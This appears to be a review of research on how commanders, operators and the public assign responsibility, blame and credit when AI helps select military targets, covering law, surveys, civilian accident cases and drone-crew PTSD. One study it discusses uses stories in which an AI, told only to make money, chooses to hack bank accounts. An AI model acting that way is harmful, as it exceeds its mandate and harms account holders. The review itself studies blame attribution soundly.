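Caspar's robot resembles a missile or an obedient drone, because it does what the commander has decided. Software that nominates targets is involved before the decision, and an officer who approves its suggestions could come to feel like an intermediary. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. In the first Brussels experiment, cadets who received a recommendation still rated their responsibility about 80% of the way up the scale. That is much closer to the ratings Caspar's commanders gave than to those of her intermediaries, though the tasks were too different for an exact comparison.

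Filler (2026) is more worried. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, he argues that confidence scores and layers of procedure can act as a "moral car wash", letting leaders experience violence as authorised by a technical process instead of as their own. The robot experiment does not refute him, because he is concerned with what happens before the order. The cadets' lower ratings after machine advice give his argument some support.

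### Can a machine be a subordinate?

The doctrine of command responsibility seems to offer a way to hold someone liable regardless of how people feel. A superior is liable if they had actual control over a subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the subordinate's crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Courts have interpreted the control requirement strictly. The appeals chamber of the Rwanda tribunal defined control as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes, and the Yugoslavia tribunal held that substantial influence over troops was not enough.

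*Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (Oimann and Salatino, 2025) examines whether the doctrine could cover autonomous weapons, with the machine in the place of the subordinate. It begins with psychological reasons to think it could. People already treat machines somewhat like comrades. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their PackBot robots names and battlefield promotions, and mourned those that were destroyed. People are also willing to blame robots, and they still hold a commander responsible for sending one. The commanders in Caspar's robot experiment likewise rated their own responsibility at least as high when they commanded a robot as when they commanded a human.

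The weakest part of Oimann and Salatino's case is their last reason, that working with an autonomous system does not seem to weaken the sense of agency in morally difficult tasks. This matches the binding results of the first Brussels experiment, which Salatino led, but the same cadets' responsibility ratings fell. Oimann and Salatino prefer binding because people can adjust their ratings to look good, but wanting to look good would more likely have kept an officer cadet's ratings high.

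Command responsibility makes a superior liable for a crime committed by someone else. War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, which a machine doesn't have, so if a machine carries out a wrongful strike, there may be no crime for which the commander can be held liable. In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose adapting command responsibility and the rules on accessories to cover such cases. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that the main pillars of accountability for war crimes need rethinking because AI already mediates human control over targeting.

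Software that only recommends targets fits the role of a subordinate even less well. The Cove's *The Standard We Have Not Yet Chosen*, written for Australian Army professionals, holds that a commander must exercise command responsibility for AI-derived target recommendations. But a commander who approves a recommendation has decided to attack, and can be directly liable for the attack if they knew the target was unlawful. The software is then closer to an adviser on the commander's staff, and a court would have to consider what the commander knew about its reliability.

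### Liability without the feeling of responsibility

Oimann and Salatino also discuss evidence against their own proposal. In the 2018 experiments, binding was weak both in people who obeyed orders and in people who gave them. They infer that a commander of machines might feel equally detached, and suggest that the true responsibility gap lies in hierarchy, whether the subordinate is a person or a machine. This inference goes further than the data, because commanders' ratings in 2018 were high and there was no sign in the robot experiment that replacing a human subordinate with a machine weakened a commander's agency.

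They see another problem in how much responsibility a commander can take over. A commander who sends out a dangerous machine is responsible for the decision to use it, but responsibility for the particular deaths is different. A human subordinate who caused them could share the blame, but a machine cannot, so some of the blame would fall on no one. Oimann and Salatino cite a reply from the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, who reject the idea that when a machine does the killing, someone must bear as much blame as a human pilot would have deserved. The reply is persuasive because blame is not a fixed amount that must be assigned to someone.

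Oimann and Salatino argue that the law may hold commanders responsible even if they feel little responsibility. How responsible people feel does not determine what they deserve. The law already punishes commanders for their soldiers' crimes even when the commanders feel no guilt, partly so that other commanders will supervise their troops.

Oimann and Salatino's example is Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese general whom an American military commission sentenced to death for atrocities by his troops in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945, including the massacre in Manila. The prosecution presented no evidence that he had ordered the killings or known of them. Yamashita said that he couldn't control his men because communications had collapsed, and that he would have punished them harshly had he known. Two US Supreme Court justices dissented strongly. Oimann and Salatino point out that the verdict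 was controversial because his control and knowledge were in doubt, and that it made no difference whether he felt responsible.

The Yamashita case is an uncomfortable precedent for commanders of autonomous weapons. General Yamashita was convicted even though he said he could neither see nor stop what his forces were doing, and these commanders could easily be in the same position. A court could convict all of them by dropping the requirements of control and knowledge, but that would punish people without fault, which judges at the International Criminal Court have ruled out under its statute. If a court keeps those requirements, it will find no one guilty for some deaths.

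Oimann and Salatino also warn against letting the law depart too far from psychology. If calling a machine a subordinate makes it a convenient scapegoat, superiors may give it tasks that they would not give to a person. The commanders in Caspar's experiment did not order more shocks through the robot than through the human, but they could not choose between the two and did not have to answer to anyone afterwards. An experiment on scapegoating would have to offer that choice and threaten a penalty.

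Commanders cannot punish software, but they can restrict it or stop using it, which gives them much of the control that the doctrine requires. Before a system's first wrongful strike, what a commander had reason to know depends on the tests and warnings they had seen. After that strike, a commander who has learned of the error and keeps using the system unchanged has a much weaker excuse.

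## Do other people blame the operator, the commander or the machine?

An operator about to approve a strike knows that others may judge it later, including superiors, investigators, reporters and the families of the dead. If the operator expects them to punish hesitation more than haste, that expectation can influence the decision. Researchers mostly study blame by giving members of the public a short story and asking how much blame each character deserves. The facts in these stories are clear and undisputed, so the answers are only a rough guide to how people react to a real strike.

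### A strike that might kill a child

*AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, uses a story from the film *Eye in the Sky*. A missile could stop terrorists from carrying out a suicide bombing, but a child is in the blast zone. Military and legal commanders have approved the strike. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI launches the missile or cancels the strike. The 720 participants in the first study each read one version, said whether the decision was morally wrong, rated the blame from 0 to 100 and explained both answers.

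Many participants did not accept that a machine can be morally at fault. The researchers concluded from explanations such as "it's a machine" that 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone denied that it could make a moral decision. The figure for the drone may be higher because people picture a drone as an aircraft and an AI as something that thinks.

Malle and colleagues left the deniers out of the analysis. Among the rest, 26% thought the pilot was wrong to cancel and 15% thought he was wrong to launch. For the two machines together, 20% thought cancelling was wrong and 28% thought launching was wrong. Blame followed a similar pattern. Blame for cancelling minus blame for launching was about 14 points higher for the pilot than for the machines. In a second study with 549 people, which compared the pilot only with the AI, this difference was about 19 points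 higher for the pilot.

People seemed to expect the same conduct from the machines as from the pilot. Before participants in the second and third studies learned what had happened, they said what the pilot, drone or AI should do, and support for launching was between 80% and 83% in each case. Malle and colleagues think blame differs because of the excuses people allow. A pilot who launches is carrying out an approved plan, and one who cancels is defying his commanders, whereas people seem to see a machine as outside the chain of command. When the third study gave the pilot full authority to decide, the extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5, though this change was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives*, add that people can find justifications for the pilot by imagining themselves in his position,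 but cannot do this for a machine.

An operator could conclude from these results that firing is safer than holding back once superiors have approved the strike. But participants strongly favoured launching in this story, where a bombing was imminent, and the pattern might reverse if the danger were less certain. The difference between humans and machines was also small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. The study is a poor guide to how much blame machines get overall, because most of the excluded participants had given them little or none.

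### A war crime by an autonomous aircraft

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, based a survey on Sparrow's example of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. In their version, General Smith sends the aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The pilot is either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI that makes its own decisions. The analysis covered 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany, who rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general from 1 to 7.

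People thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions, but they divided the responsibility differently. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations. In the United States and Germany, his average responsibility rating was clearly above the midpoint only when he had sent the AI, while in Japan it was above the midpoint in both versions.

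The AI's average responsibility rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to it in Japan. Kneer and Christen call this astonishing, since philosophers widely agree that such systems are not fit targets for moral blame. Because they had asked about causal responsibility separately, they doubt that people meant only that the AI had caused the deaths. But an average near the midpoint can also come from a split between people who blame the AI heavily and people who find the idea absurd. Such a split is plausible, because many people in Malle's study refused to judge the drone.

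The average responsibility of the pilot and general together did not differ reliably between the two versions. Kneer and Christen link this to what the philosopher John Danaher calls a retribution gap. He argues that people want to punish somebody for serious harm, so when nobody deserves punishment, they may pick an innocent person or a machine. The result fits his argument, but people may also have a good reason to blame the general more if they think that sending out an AI that chooses its own targets is riskier than sending an experienced pilot. A survey could separate the two explanations by varying how carefully the general had tested the aircraft.

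Kneer and Christen also write that people partly excuse superiors who work with autonomous systems, but their participants' ratings of the general suggest the opposite. Participants did hold the general who sent the AI less responsible than a human pilot who did the bombing himself. A general therefore cannot count on people to blame the machine instead of him, but replacing the pilot with an AI still removes the person they would have held most responsible.

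In both military surveys, the AI replaced the pilot instead of working with a human operator, so participants could not blame a person who had approved its recommendation. The main theory about how much blame such a person receives comes from civilian accidents.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame despite having had little control over the system. Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation. This can happen by accident or by design.

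Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the water supply, and the reactor shut itself down as planned. A relief valve then opened and jammed, and cooling water drained away. Some of the backup pipes were useless because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room indicated this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

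Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error. It later emerged that the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters and had told workers to use a shortcut when testing the valves. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the focus on their actions hid the decisions of the managers, designers and regulators who had left them with misleading instruments.

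She sees the same danger in a 2018 case in Arizona, where a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly.

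These cases show that operators can take most of the public blame. It is harder to show that they took more than they deserved, because the operators at Three Mile Island did switch off the pumps and the safety driver did look away. Elish also chose accidents that illustrate her idea, so we cannot infer from them how common the pattern is.

Devitt (2022) applies the idea to war. She predicts that after civilian deaths, society will probably punish the operators in human-AI teams, while the people who create, deploy and maintain the software face little accountability. She calls these operators "cooked apples", meaning good soldiers whose working conditions prevent them from acting on their own moral judgment. The term plays on "bad apples", which often describes soldiers who kill without justification. She argues for this prediction but did not survey people about whom they would blame.

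Some experiments seem to contradict the theory. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read about driving mistakes that led to crashes and blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, asked students about a runaway trolley that would kill either five people or one. The students gave an AI program 44 points of blame out of 100 and a railway worker 32, whichever outcome was chosen. When the choice was whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley, there was no longer a reliable difference between the human and the AI. Other driving studies have produced conflicting results, as *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* notes.

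These experiments refute the idea that people always blame a machine less than they blame a person. Elish's theory is about what happens to a person who shares the work with a machine, and the experiments do not refute it because in each story either a person or a machine was in charge.

### Sharing the blame with an AI

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues directly tested how people divide responsibility for shared work in a civilian setting. Their four experiments, with 1,801 participants, described a two-member bank team that processed loan applications and made a mistake. The first member was always human, and the second was either another employee or an AI. The story didn't indicate who was at fault. Participants divided responsibility using a slider from 0 (all on the second member) to 100 (all on the first). Some imagined being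 the first member, while others judged a stranger.

| First member | Mistake | Share when paired with an AI | Share when paired with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Stranger | Falsified finances | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| Stranger | Filing error | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Participant | Loans too large to repay | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Stranger | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 |
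| Participant | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In every comparison, the human got a larger share of the blame when the teammate was an AI. The difference ranged from 7 to 13 points, or up to 14 in the paper's overview, which gives a slightly different average for the falsified finances. People accepted the larger share even when they were the ones being blamed. The seriousness of the mistake made no reliable difference, though even the worst loan was far less serious than a death.

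These results can be reconciled with the Belgian experiments, in which cadets felt less responsible when an AI advised them than when they decided alone, because the bank experiments compared an AI partner with a human one. A person working alone has nobody to share responsibility with, so adding any partner can reduce how responsible they feel, but an AI may reduce it less than a colleague would. The commanders in Caspar's experiments felt at least as responsible with a robot subordinate as with a human one, which is consistent with this explanation. No experiment has yet compared working alone, with a human and with an AI on the same task.

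The slider itself may explain part of the effect. Suppose a loan officer thinks she deserves 40 points of blame for the mistake whoever her partner is. She would give a human colleague 60 points, but an AI only 30. Her share of the total is then:

With a colleague: 40 / (40 + 60) = 40%

With an AI: 40 / (40 + 30) = 57%

Her share rises by 17 points even though she blames herself no more than before. The experiments therefore show that people give an AI less of the responsibility than they would give a human teammate, but not that working with an AI makes a person feel guiltier or deserve harsher treatment.

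Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to autonomy. Participants thought the human had more freedom to decide than the AI. In the second experiment, this difference statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the human's share rose on average. The extent to which participants saw the AI as having a mind did not explain the shift. The evidence about autonomy is only suggestive, because participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, and some may have used their ratings to justify the answer they had already given.

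In the fourth experiment, participants who imagined working with the AI gave themselves 55.6 points, while those who judged a stranger called Jo in the same position gave Jo 64.1. Operators who judge by their own sense of responsibility may therefore underestimate how much other people will blame them.

### Who chose the harmful act?

If people assign blame according to who was free to decide, they should shift it to the machine when the machine makes the harmful choice. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested this with stories about stealing money from bank accounts. In some stories a person instructed an AI, and in others the AI instructed the person. The instruction was either to hack the accounts or just to make money, in which case the recipient chose to hack them. Participants rated the blame for the person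 and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame one more without blaming the other less.

| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human told the AI to hack, and it did | 87 | 47 |
| Human told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI told the human to hack, and the human did | 87 | 57 |
| AI told the human to make money, and the human chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

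People mostly blamed whoever carried out the hack, but when a human ordered the AI to do it, they blamed the human more than the AI. So the AI got most of the blame only when it both chose the harmful means and carried them out. In a further version, the AI also set its own goal, which hardly changed the ratings. People seemed to care much more about who had decided to steal than about who had first wanted the money.

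The third row comes closest to the case of an operator who fires because software recommends it. People blamed a human who followed the machine's instruction as much as one who had ordered the hack. But anyone who empties a stranger's bank account knows that it is wrong, while an operator who acts on a mistaken identification may believe that the target is lawful. So the result is a better guide to how people would judge an operator who obeyed an obviously criminal recommendation than to how they would judge one who made an honest mistake.

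How the stories described the system also affected how much people blamed the human user. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the safety tests or ignored their results, people blamed the user less, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. When the researchers instead described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing in both versions. A news report that names the company behind a targeting system and explains its parts might likewise draw blame away from the operator, but nobody has tested this with a strike.

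Surgery provides another civilian comparison. In *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, people named the party responsible when operations involving different kinds of robot harmed patients. When the surgeon made the decisions, 48.9% of answers named the surgeon. When the robot made most or all of them, 39.5% named the surgeon, 25.1% the manufacturer and 21.3% the hospital. Much as Elish would predict, the surgeon remained the most common choice despite making few or none of the decisions. But when a robot carrying out the surgeon's plan malfunctioned, 63.4% of answers named the manufacturer.

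The civilian evidence supports part of the crumple zone theory. People tend to assign a lot of responsibility to a human who works with a machine, even when that human had little control. But they sometimes also blame the machine or its maker, especially when they know that the machine failed or that the maker neglected its tests. Their judgments depend heavily on what they learn about the system, and outsiders may learn very little after a military strike.

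The public may not learn who the operator was. The survey respondents knew who was involved, even when the surveys left open who was at fault, but an armed force can withhold names and describe a strike in its own terms. In *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, Talbert and Wolfendale argue that the term "honest errors" unjustifiably excuses the people involved in accidental killings of civilians in American drone campaigns in Iraq, Syria, Afghanistan and elsewhere. If they are right, an armed force can protect both its operators and its equipment from blame, and the public may end up blaming no one in particular.

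## Do operators claim credit for success and pass on blame for failure?

Research on blame usually starts from a disaster, but operators can also claim credit when a strike succeeds. Psychologists have found that people tend to credit themselves for good results and blame other people or circumstances for bad ones, which is called the self-serving bias. It predicts that an operator will credit their own judgment after hitting an ammunition lorry, but will blame the software that labelled the target after hitting a lorry full of furniture.

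Jia, Wu and Sundar write in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?* that the bias is stronger when people are watched, have a free choice and see the result as important to their self-image. Drone operators work in front of others and presumably care a great deal about the result, but their orders leave them less choice than most people have in a laboratory game.

An operator who takes credit for hits and blames the software for misses may be accurate rather than biased. If a skilled operator works with poor software, the successes will be due more to the operator and the failures more to the software. Experimenters can rule out this explanation by setting the outcome themselves, so that it doesn't depend on how well the operator or the software performed.

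### Do good outcomes feel more like one's own?

People usually rate their own control higher after a good outcome. Kaiser, Buciuman and colleagues (2021), in *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation*, reviewed experiments in which an action led to a pleasant or harsh sound, a happy or unhappy face, a win or loss in a gamble, or success or failure in a movement task. Most found this pattern. The higher ratings may be sensible in a movement task, where hitting the target is some evidence of control, but they look more like bias in a game of chance, where winning is not evidence of control.

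The results for intentional binding are much less consistent. In *It's Not My Fault* (Takahata, Takahashi and colleagues, 2012), people learned to associate certain tones with winning or losing money. Binding was weaker when their keypress produced a loss tone than when it produced a gain tone or a neutral one. Gains did not strengthen binding beyond the neutral level, so the participants seemed to distance themselves from failure without claiming extra credit for success. Yoshie and Haggard (2013) got a similar result with keypresses that set off either cheers and laughter or screams and retching.

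Three later experiments did not reproduce that result. *How much does emotional valence of action outcomes affect temporal binding?* (Moreton, Callan and Hughes, 2017) first tested smiling and frowning emoticons with 80 people, then photographs of happy, disgusted and frightened faces with 89. Neither experiment showed any effect on binding, although a separate group rated the pictures as at least as emotional as the original sounds. A third experiment repeated the 2013 procedure with the original sounds and 24 people. Binding averaged 280 milliseconds for pleasant sounds and 235 for unpleasant ones, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.24). Relative to the variation between people, the effect was about a third as large as in 2013. Twenty-four people were enough to detect an effect of the original size but far too few to detect one that small. The replication therefore suggests that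 the first estimate was too high and leaves open whether there is any effect.

Expectations may matter, but experiments disagree about how. *Effects of emotional valence on sense of agency require a predictive model* (Yoshie and Haggard, 2017) found that bad outcomes weakened binding only when people could predict them. *Emotional valence, sense of agency and responsibility* (Christensen, Yoshie and colleagues, 2016) found that good outcomes strengthened one component of binding only when they were unexpected. *The enhancement of temporal binding effect after negative social feedback* (2024) found stronger binding after negative feedback than after positive.

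Mariano, Devoto and Zapparoli (2025), in *Feeling in control when things go well*, combined the published experiments in a meta-analysis and found that binding was, on average, stronger for good outcomes than for bad ones. The analysis covered 21 studies and more than a thousand participants, according to *Did you know that the control you feel influences your action?* (2025), a summary by its funder, the Bial Foundation. This average deserves more weight than any single experiment, but small published studies tend to exaggerate effects, and a meta-analysis that combines them can exaggerate too.

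In the meta-analysis, the pattern was sometimes reversed when the outcome was morally charged or physically painful, with stronger binding for bad outcomes than for good ones. These exceptions matter more here than the average, because a strike that kills civilians is an extreme case of a morally charged outcome. If the reversal holds for such strikes, operators would feel more closely tied to their worst mistakes than to their successes, the opposite of what the self-serving bias predicts. But binding is a doubtful measure of agency, and none of these experiments involved anything close to a death.

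An experiment on harming a stranger gives no clear support to either prediction. In *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 27 students who could earn half a yuan each time they gave a stranger an electric shock. The shocks were fake, but the students thought they were real. In some blocks they chose freely, and in others they had to obey commands to shock. Each keypress produced a pleasant or unpleasant sound. When the students were under orders, binding was stronger for pleasant sounds. But their ratings of control depended on whether they had been free to choose and did not vary with the sound. The sounds were unrelated to whether the stranger suffered, so a pleasant sound did not make the shock a success.

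In *To follow or not to follow* (Reis, Weller and Muth, 2022), people played a digital shell game in which they got a hint before picking a cup. A correct choice won money and a wrong one lost it. Players rated their agency higher after wins than after losses, as the self-serving bias predicts, but binding was stronger after losses. They also rated their agency higher when they went against the hint than when they followed it, but binding did not differ between the two. Operators might similarly feel that a decision is more their own when they overrule the software, and following its advice might make them less inclined to claim credit for a success or accept blame for a failure.

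### Sharing the credit with a machine

Jia and colleagues tested whether people show a self-serving bias when their partner is a machine. They sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a phone app introduced as an intelligent teammate. Afterwards they told each student that they had ranked either first or 68th out of 74 players, a rank assigned in advance regardless of how well the student did.

Winners and losers did not differ reliably in how much control they reported having (p = 0.06) or in how deliberately they thought the app had acted (p = 0.15). The difference in control was close to significant and in the direction of a self-serving bias, and with 31 people the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. But the less sociable students, who did claim more control after winning, also saw less intention in the app after losing, when a wish to blame it should have led them to see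 more. The experiment also did not measure credit or blame, and someone can think an app did nothing deliberately and still blame it for sending them the wrong way.

People can also shift credit and blame in the same direction. In *Who Should I Blame?*, Kim and Hinds (2006) varied how autonomous a robot was. When it was more autonomous, people gave it more of both the credit and the blame, and gave less to themselves and to the other participants. They seem to have adjusted both to how much the robot had decided for itself, whereas a self-serving person would have kept the credit and passed on the blame.

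When the robot explained what it was doing, people blamed the other participants less, but they did not blame the robot less. The explanations reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous. This may be because people suspect their colleagues when an autonomous machine acts without explanation and they don't know who caused the action. If so, a targeting system that explains its recommendations might make the rest of the crew less likely to suspect the operator, though working with a hospital robot is very different from working in a strike cell.

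Later work supports the effect of autonomy on blame but did not test whether it extends to credit. In *Attributing Blame to Robots*, an experiment described by NC State, people usually blamed the robot for an error when they believed that it was autonomous and that the human was only monitoring it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* also covered only mistakes, and found that people took more responsibility when working with an AI than with another person. That result counts against a simple self-serving bias, because participants could have blamed the AI and mostly didn't.

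*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) compared success with failure, but asked observers instead of the people involved. In its stories, a driver had an AI assistant that could warn of danger by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was either active or inactive, and the car either crashed or avoided a crash. The 746 participants rated the responsibility of the driver and the assistant from −100 to 100. Speech and vibration produced the same results.

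Observers held the driver much more responsible than an active assistant for a crash, but held the two about equally responsible for avoiding one. When the car crashed, the driver's responsibility rating was 28 points lower with an active assistant than with an inactive one, and the assistant's was 47 points higher. When the driver avoided the crash, the driver's rating was 43 points lower with an active assistant, and the assistant's was 137 points higher.

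Longin and colleagues call this an outcome bias, but the observers may have had a good reason for it. An active assistant gave a warning in both versions, so it had probably helped when the driver avoided the crash. A driver who crashed anyway had failed to use the warning. The nearest military equivalent is an operator who ignores a correct warning that a building is a hospital. Observers might well blame the software more when it mistakes a hospital for a barracks.

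The researchers also asked one group about crashes and, later, a different group about avoided crashes, so differences between the groups could have contributed to the result. In a follow-up with 194 people, they replaced the AI with an ordinary warning device, and observers gave the device no responsibility for a crash. They did not test whether it would get credit for preventing one. Whether people would hold a computerized rifle sight partly responsible could depend on whether they think of it as AI or as an improved optical sight.

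### Medals and points

Armed forces also have to decide who deserves credit for remote warfare, and in the US this led to a public dispute. In February 2013 the defense secretary, Leon Panetta, created the Distinguished Warfare Medal for extraordinary achievements that directly affected combat operations. Drone operators and cyber specialists far from the fighting could receive it, and it was to rank above the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart. Veterans' organisations and members of Congress objected that a person at a console could receive a higher honour than a soldier wounded in battle. Panetta's successor, Chuck Hagel, ordered a review in March and cancelled the medal in April, before anyone had received it.

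Hagel proposed a small device to attach to existing medals instead. In 2016 the Pentagon introduced the "R" device, for "remote", to mark awards earned by directly affecting an operation from a distance. It kept the "V" device for valour and added a "C" device for service under combat conditions. Recording danger and effect separately settled the argument about rank.

The dispute was about risk, and hardly anyone doubted that drone crews had caused the effects for which they would be honoured. Software raises a different problem, because it can reduce an operator's part in causing the effect without changing the danger the operator faces. The "R" device, as the Pentagon announced it, does not distinguish between an operator who found the target and one who approved a target that software had found. Officers who write award recommendations could still take the difference into account.

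Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus program gives units points for verified hits, which they can exchange for drones and other equipment. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) describes how troops upload video of their strikes to DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield management system, and specialists at Brave1, the government's defence technology program, check it. The defence ministry recorded about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October, or some 8,300 a day. A hit means the drone struck its intended target, but the target may have survived.

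The number of points depends on the target. On December 4, 2026, the ministry announced that short-range air defence units would earn five times the usual points for shooting down jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones instead of piston-engined Shahed types (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*). It is unclear whether the points program treats AI-guided strikes differently from others. Video of the impact alone may not show whether a pilot or software steered the last few hundred metres.

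Giving the points to the unit avoids dividing credit between a pilot and the software. It also gives units a stronger reason to document their successes carefully than to document their misses. In the points program, footage is used to confirm successes, though it could also serve as evidence of fault. Operators may learn to think of a strike as a score for the team, which could weaken any personal claim to credit, but it's impossible to tell from the point totals whether this happens.

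### Testing credit in a lethal task

There is very little direct evidence on how operators take credit for AI-guided killing. The experiments on outcomes used sounds, faces, money and a treasure hunt. The medals and points show what institutions reward, which may differ from what operators feel. The closest data come from the time-pressure experiment in Brussels, and separating its responsibility ratings by outcome would be an easy first step.

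A full experiment would have operators decide on simulated strikes alone, with an AI adviser and with a human adviser. After each decision, the computer would choose a good or bad outcome at random, and the operators would rate their own responsibility. The effect of the AI on self-serving answers would be:

D = (success with AI − failure with AI) − (success alone − failure alone)

Suppose operators working alone rate themselves at 80 after successes and 70 after failures, and operators working with the AI rate themselves at 75 and 50. The gap grows from 10 points to 25, so D = 25 − 10 = 15. The AI has made their answers more self-serving, mostly by letting them accept less blame for failures. If the AI lowers both ratings equally, D is zero, and operators are claiming less credit for successes and accepting less blame for failures. Longin's observers rated the driver 18 points higher for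 avoiding a crash than for having one when the assistant was inactive, but only 3 points higher when it was active, so D was −15. Comparing operators with observers of the same strikes would show whether operators expect more credit than others will give them.

Including a human adviser would show whether any effect is specific to machines. Operators would also need to record a first judgment before seeing the advice. They would need to rate credit, blame and responsibility separately, because a soldier who has killed the right person may accept full responsibility but want no credit, whereas someone who has won a treasure hunt might want both.

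## What do drone crews and targeting officers report about their own part in killing?

The experiments described so far involved no real deaths, but the crews of American Predator and Reaper drones have killed people since the early 2000s, often from control rooms thousands of miles away. Military researchers have surveyed and interviewed these crews for more than a decade. Most of the crews worked before AI began nominating targets, so their accounts mainly concern the effects of distance and video. Far fewer people have spoken about approving targets that software picked out.

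### Post-traumatic stress in drone crews

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a condition in which someone who has lived through or witnessed a terrible event keeps reliving it, avoids reminders of it and stays on edge for more than a month. For *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone pilots, sensor operators and intelligence coordinators. Participants rated how much each of 17 symptoms had bothered them in the past month. Forty-seven (4.3%) reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD. This is at the low end of estimates for troops returning from the battlefield, which range from 4% to 18%.

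Operators who had spent more than two years at their station were 2.6 times as likely to meet the criteria as those who had spent less time there, and those who worked more than 50 hours a week were 2.4 times as likely as those who worked less. Both results are uncertain because there were few cases and neither effect remained statistically significant in a model that also included rank, shifts and other factors. Chappelle and colleagues did not ask which traumatic events the operators had experienced, so they could not separate the effects of killing from those of long hours and night work. About half of the operators did not respond. Some who did may have played down their symptoms, because the invitation came from their commanders and respondents may have doubted that the survey was anonymous.

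A later survey by the same Air Force team, *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), covered 715 crew members who had watched at least one traumatic event in real time. Of these, 6.15% met the criteria for PTSD. The odds were again higher for crew members who worked long weeks. They were also higher for those who had more often seen enemy forces kill bystanders, or more often felt shared responsibility for the injury or death of bystanders. These events predicted PTSD whether or not the crew had anticipated the risk.

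The last result shows that distress and blame can differ. A crew that could not have foreseen a bystander's death deserves less blame for it than one that knew the risk, but the survey gives no evidence that such crews were less likely to develop PTSD. Seeing the enemy kill bystanders also predicted PTSD, although the crew had not caused those deaths. The result for shared responsibility is harder to interpret because guilt often accompanies PTSD. Feeling responsible may have made people ill, or people who were already ill may have blamed themselves more in hindsight.

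Medical records suggest lower rates of PTSD than the surveys do. Otto and Webber compared 709 drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft in the US Air Force and found similar rates of mental health problems after adjustment, according to Psychiatric News' *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes* (2013). Fewer than 1% of the drone pilots had a PTSD diagnosis, according to Chappelle and colleagues. The largest study, Nelson, Wilson and Kurina's *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (2022), examined the records of 678,548 enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014, including 2,856 drone operators. Doctors had diagnosed PTSD in 3.26% of the operators and 6.87% of the other soldiers. After adjustment for age, combat deployments and other differences, the operators' rate of new diagnoses was 34% lower.

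Many of those Army operators may never have fired a weapon, because much of their work was reconnaissance. They were less likely than other soldiers to be screened for PTSD, and among those screened, operators' scores did not reliably differ from other soldiers' scores. Nelson and colleagues suggest that operators may hide symptoms to avoid losing their duties. A diagnosis requires someone to seek help or a doctor to notice a problem, so records probably miss more cases than anonymous surveys do.

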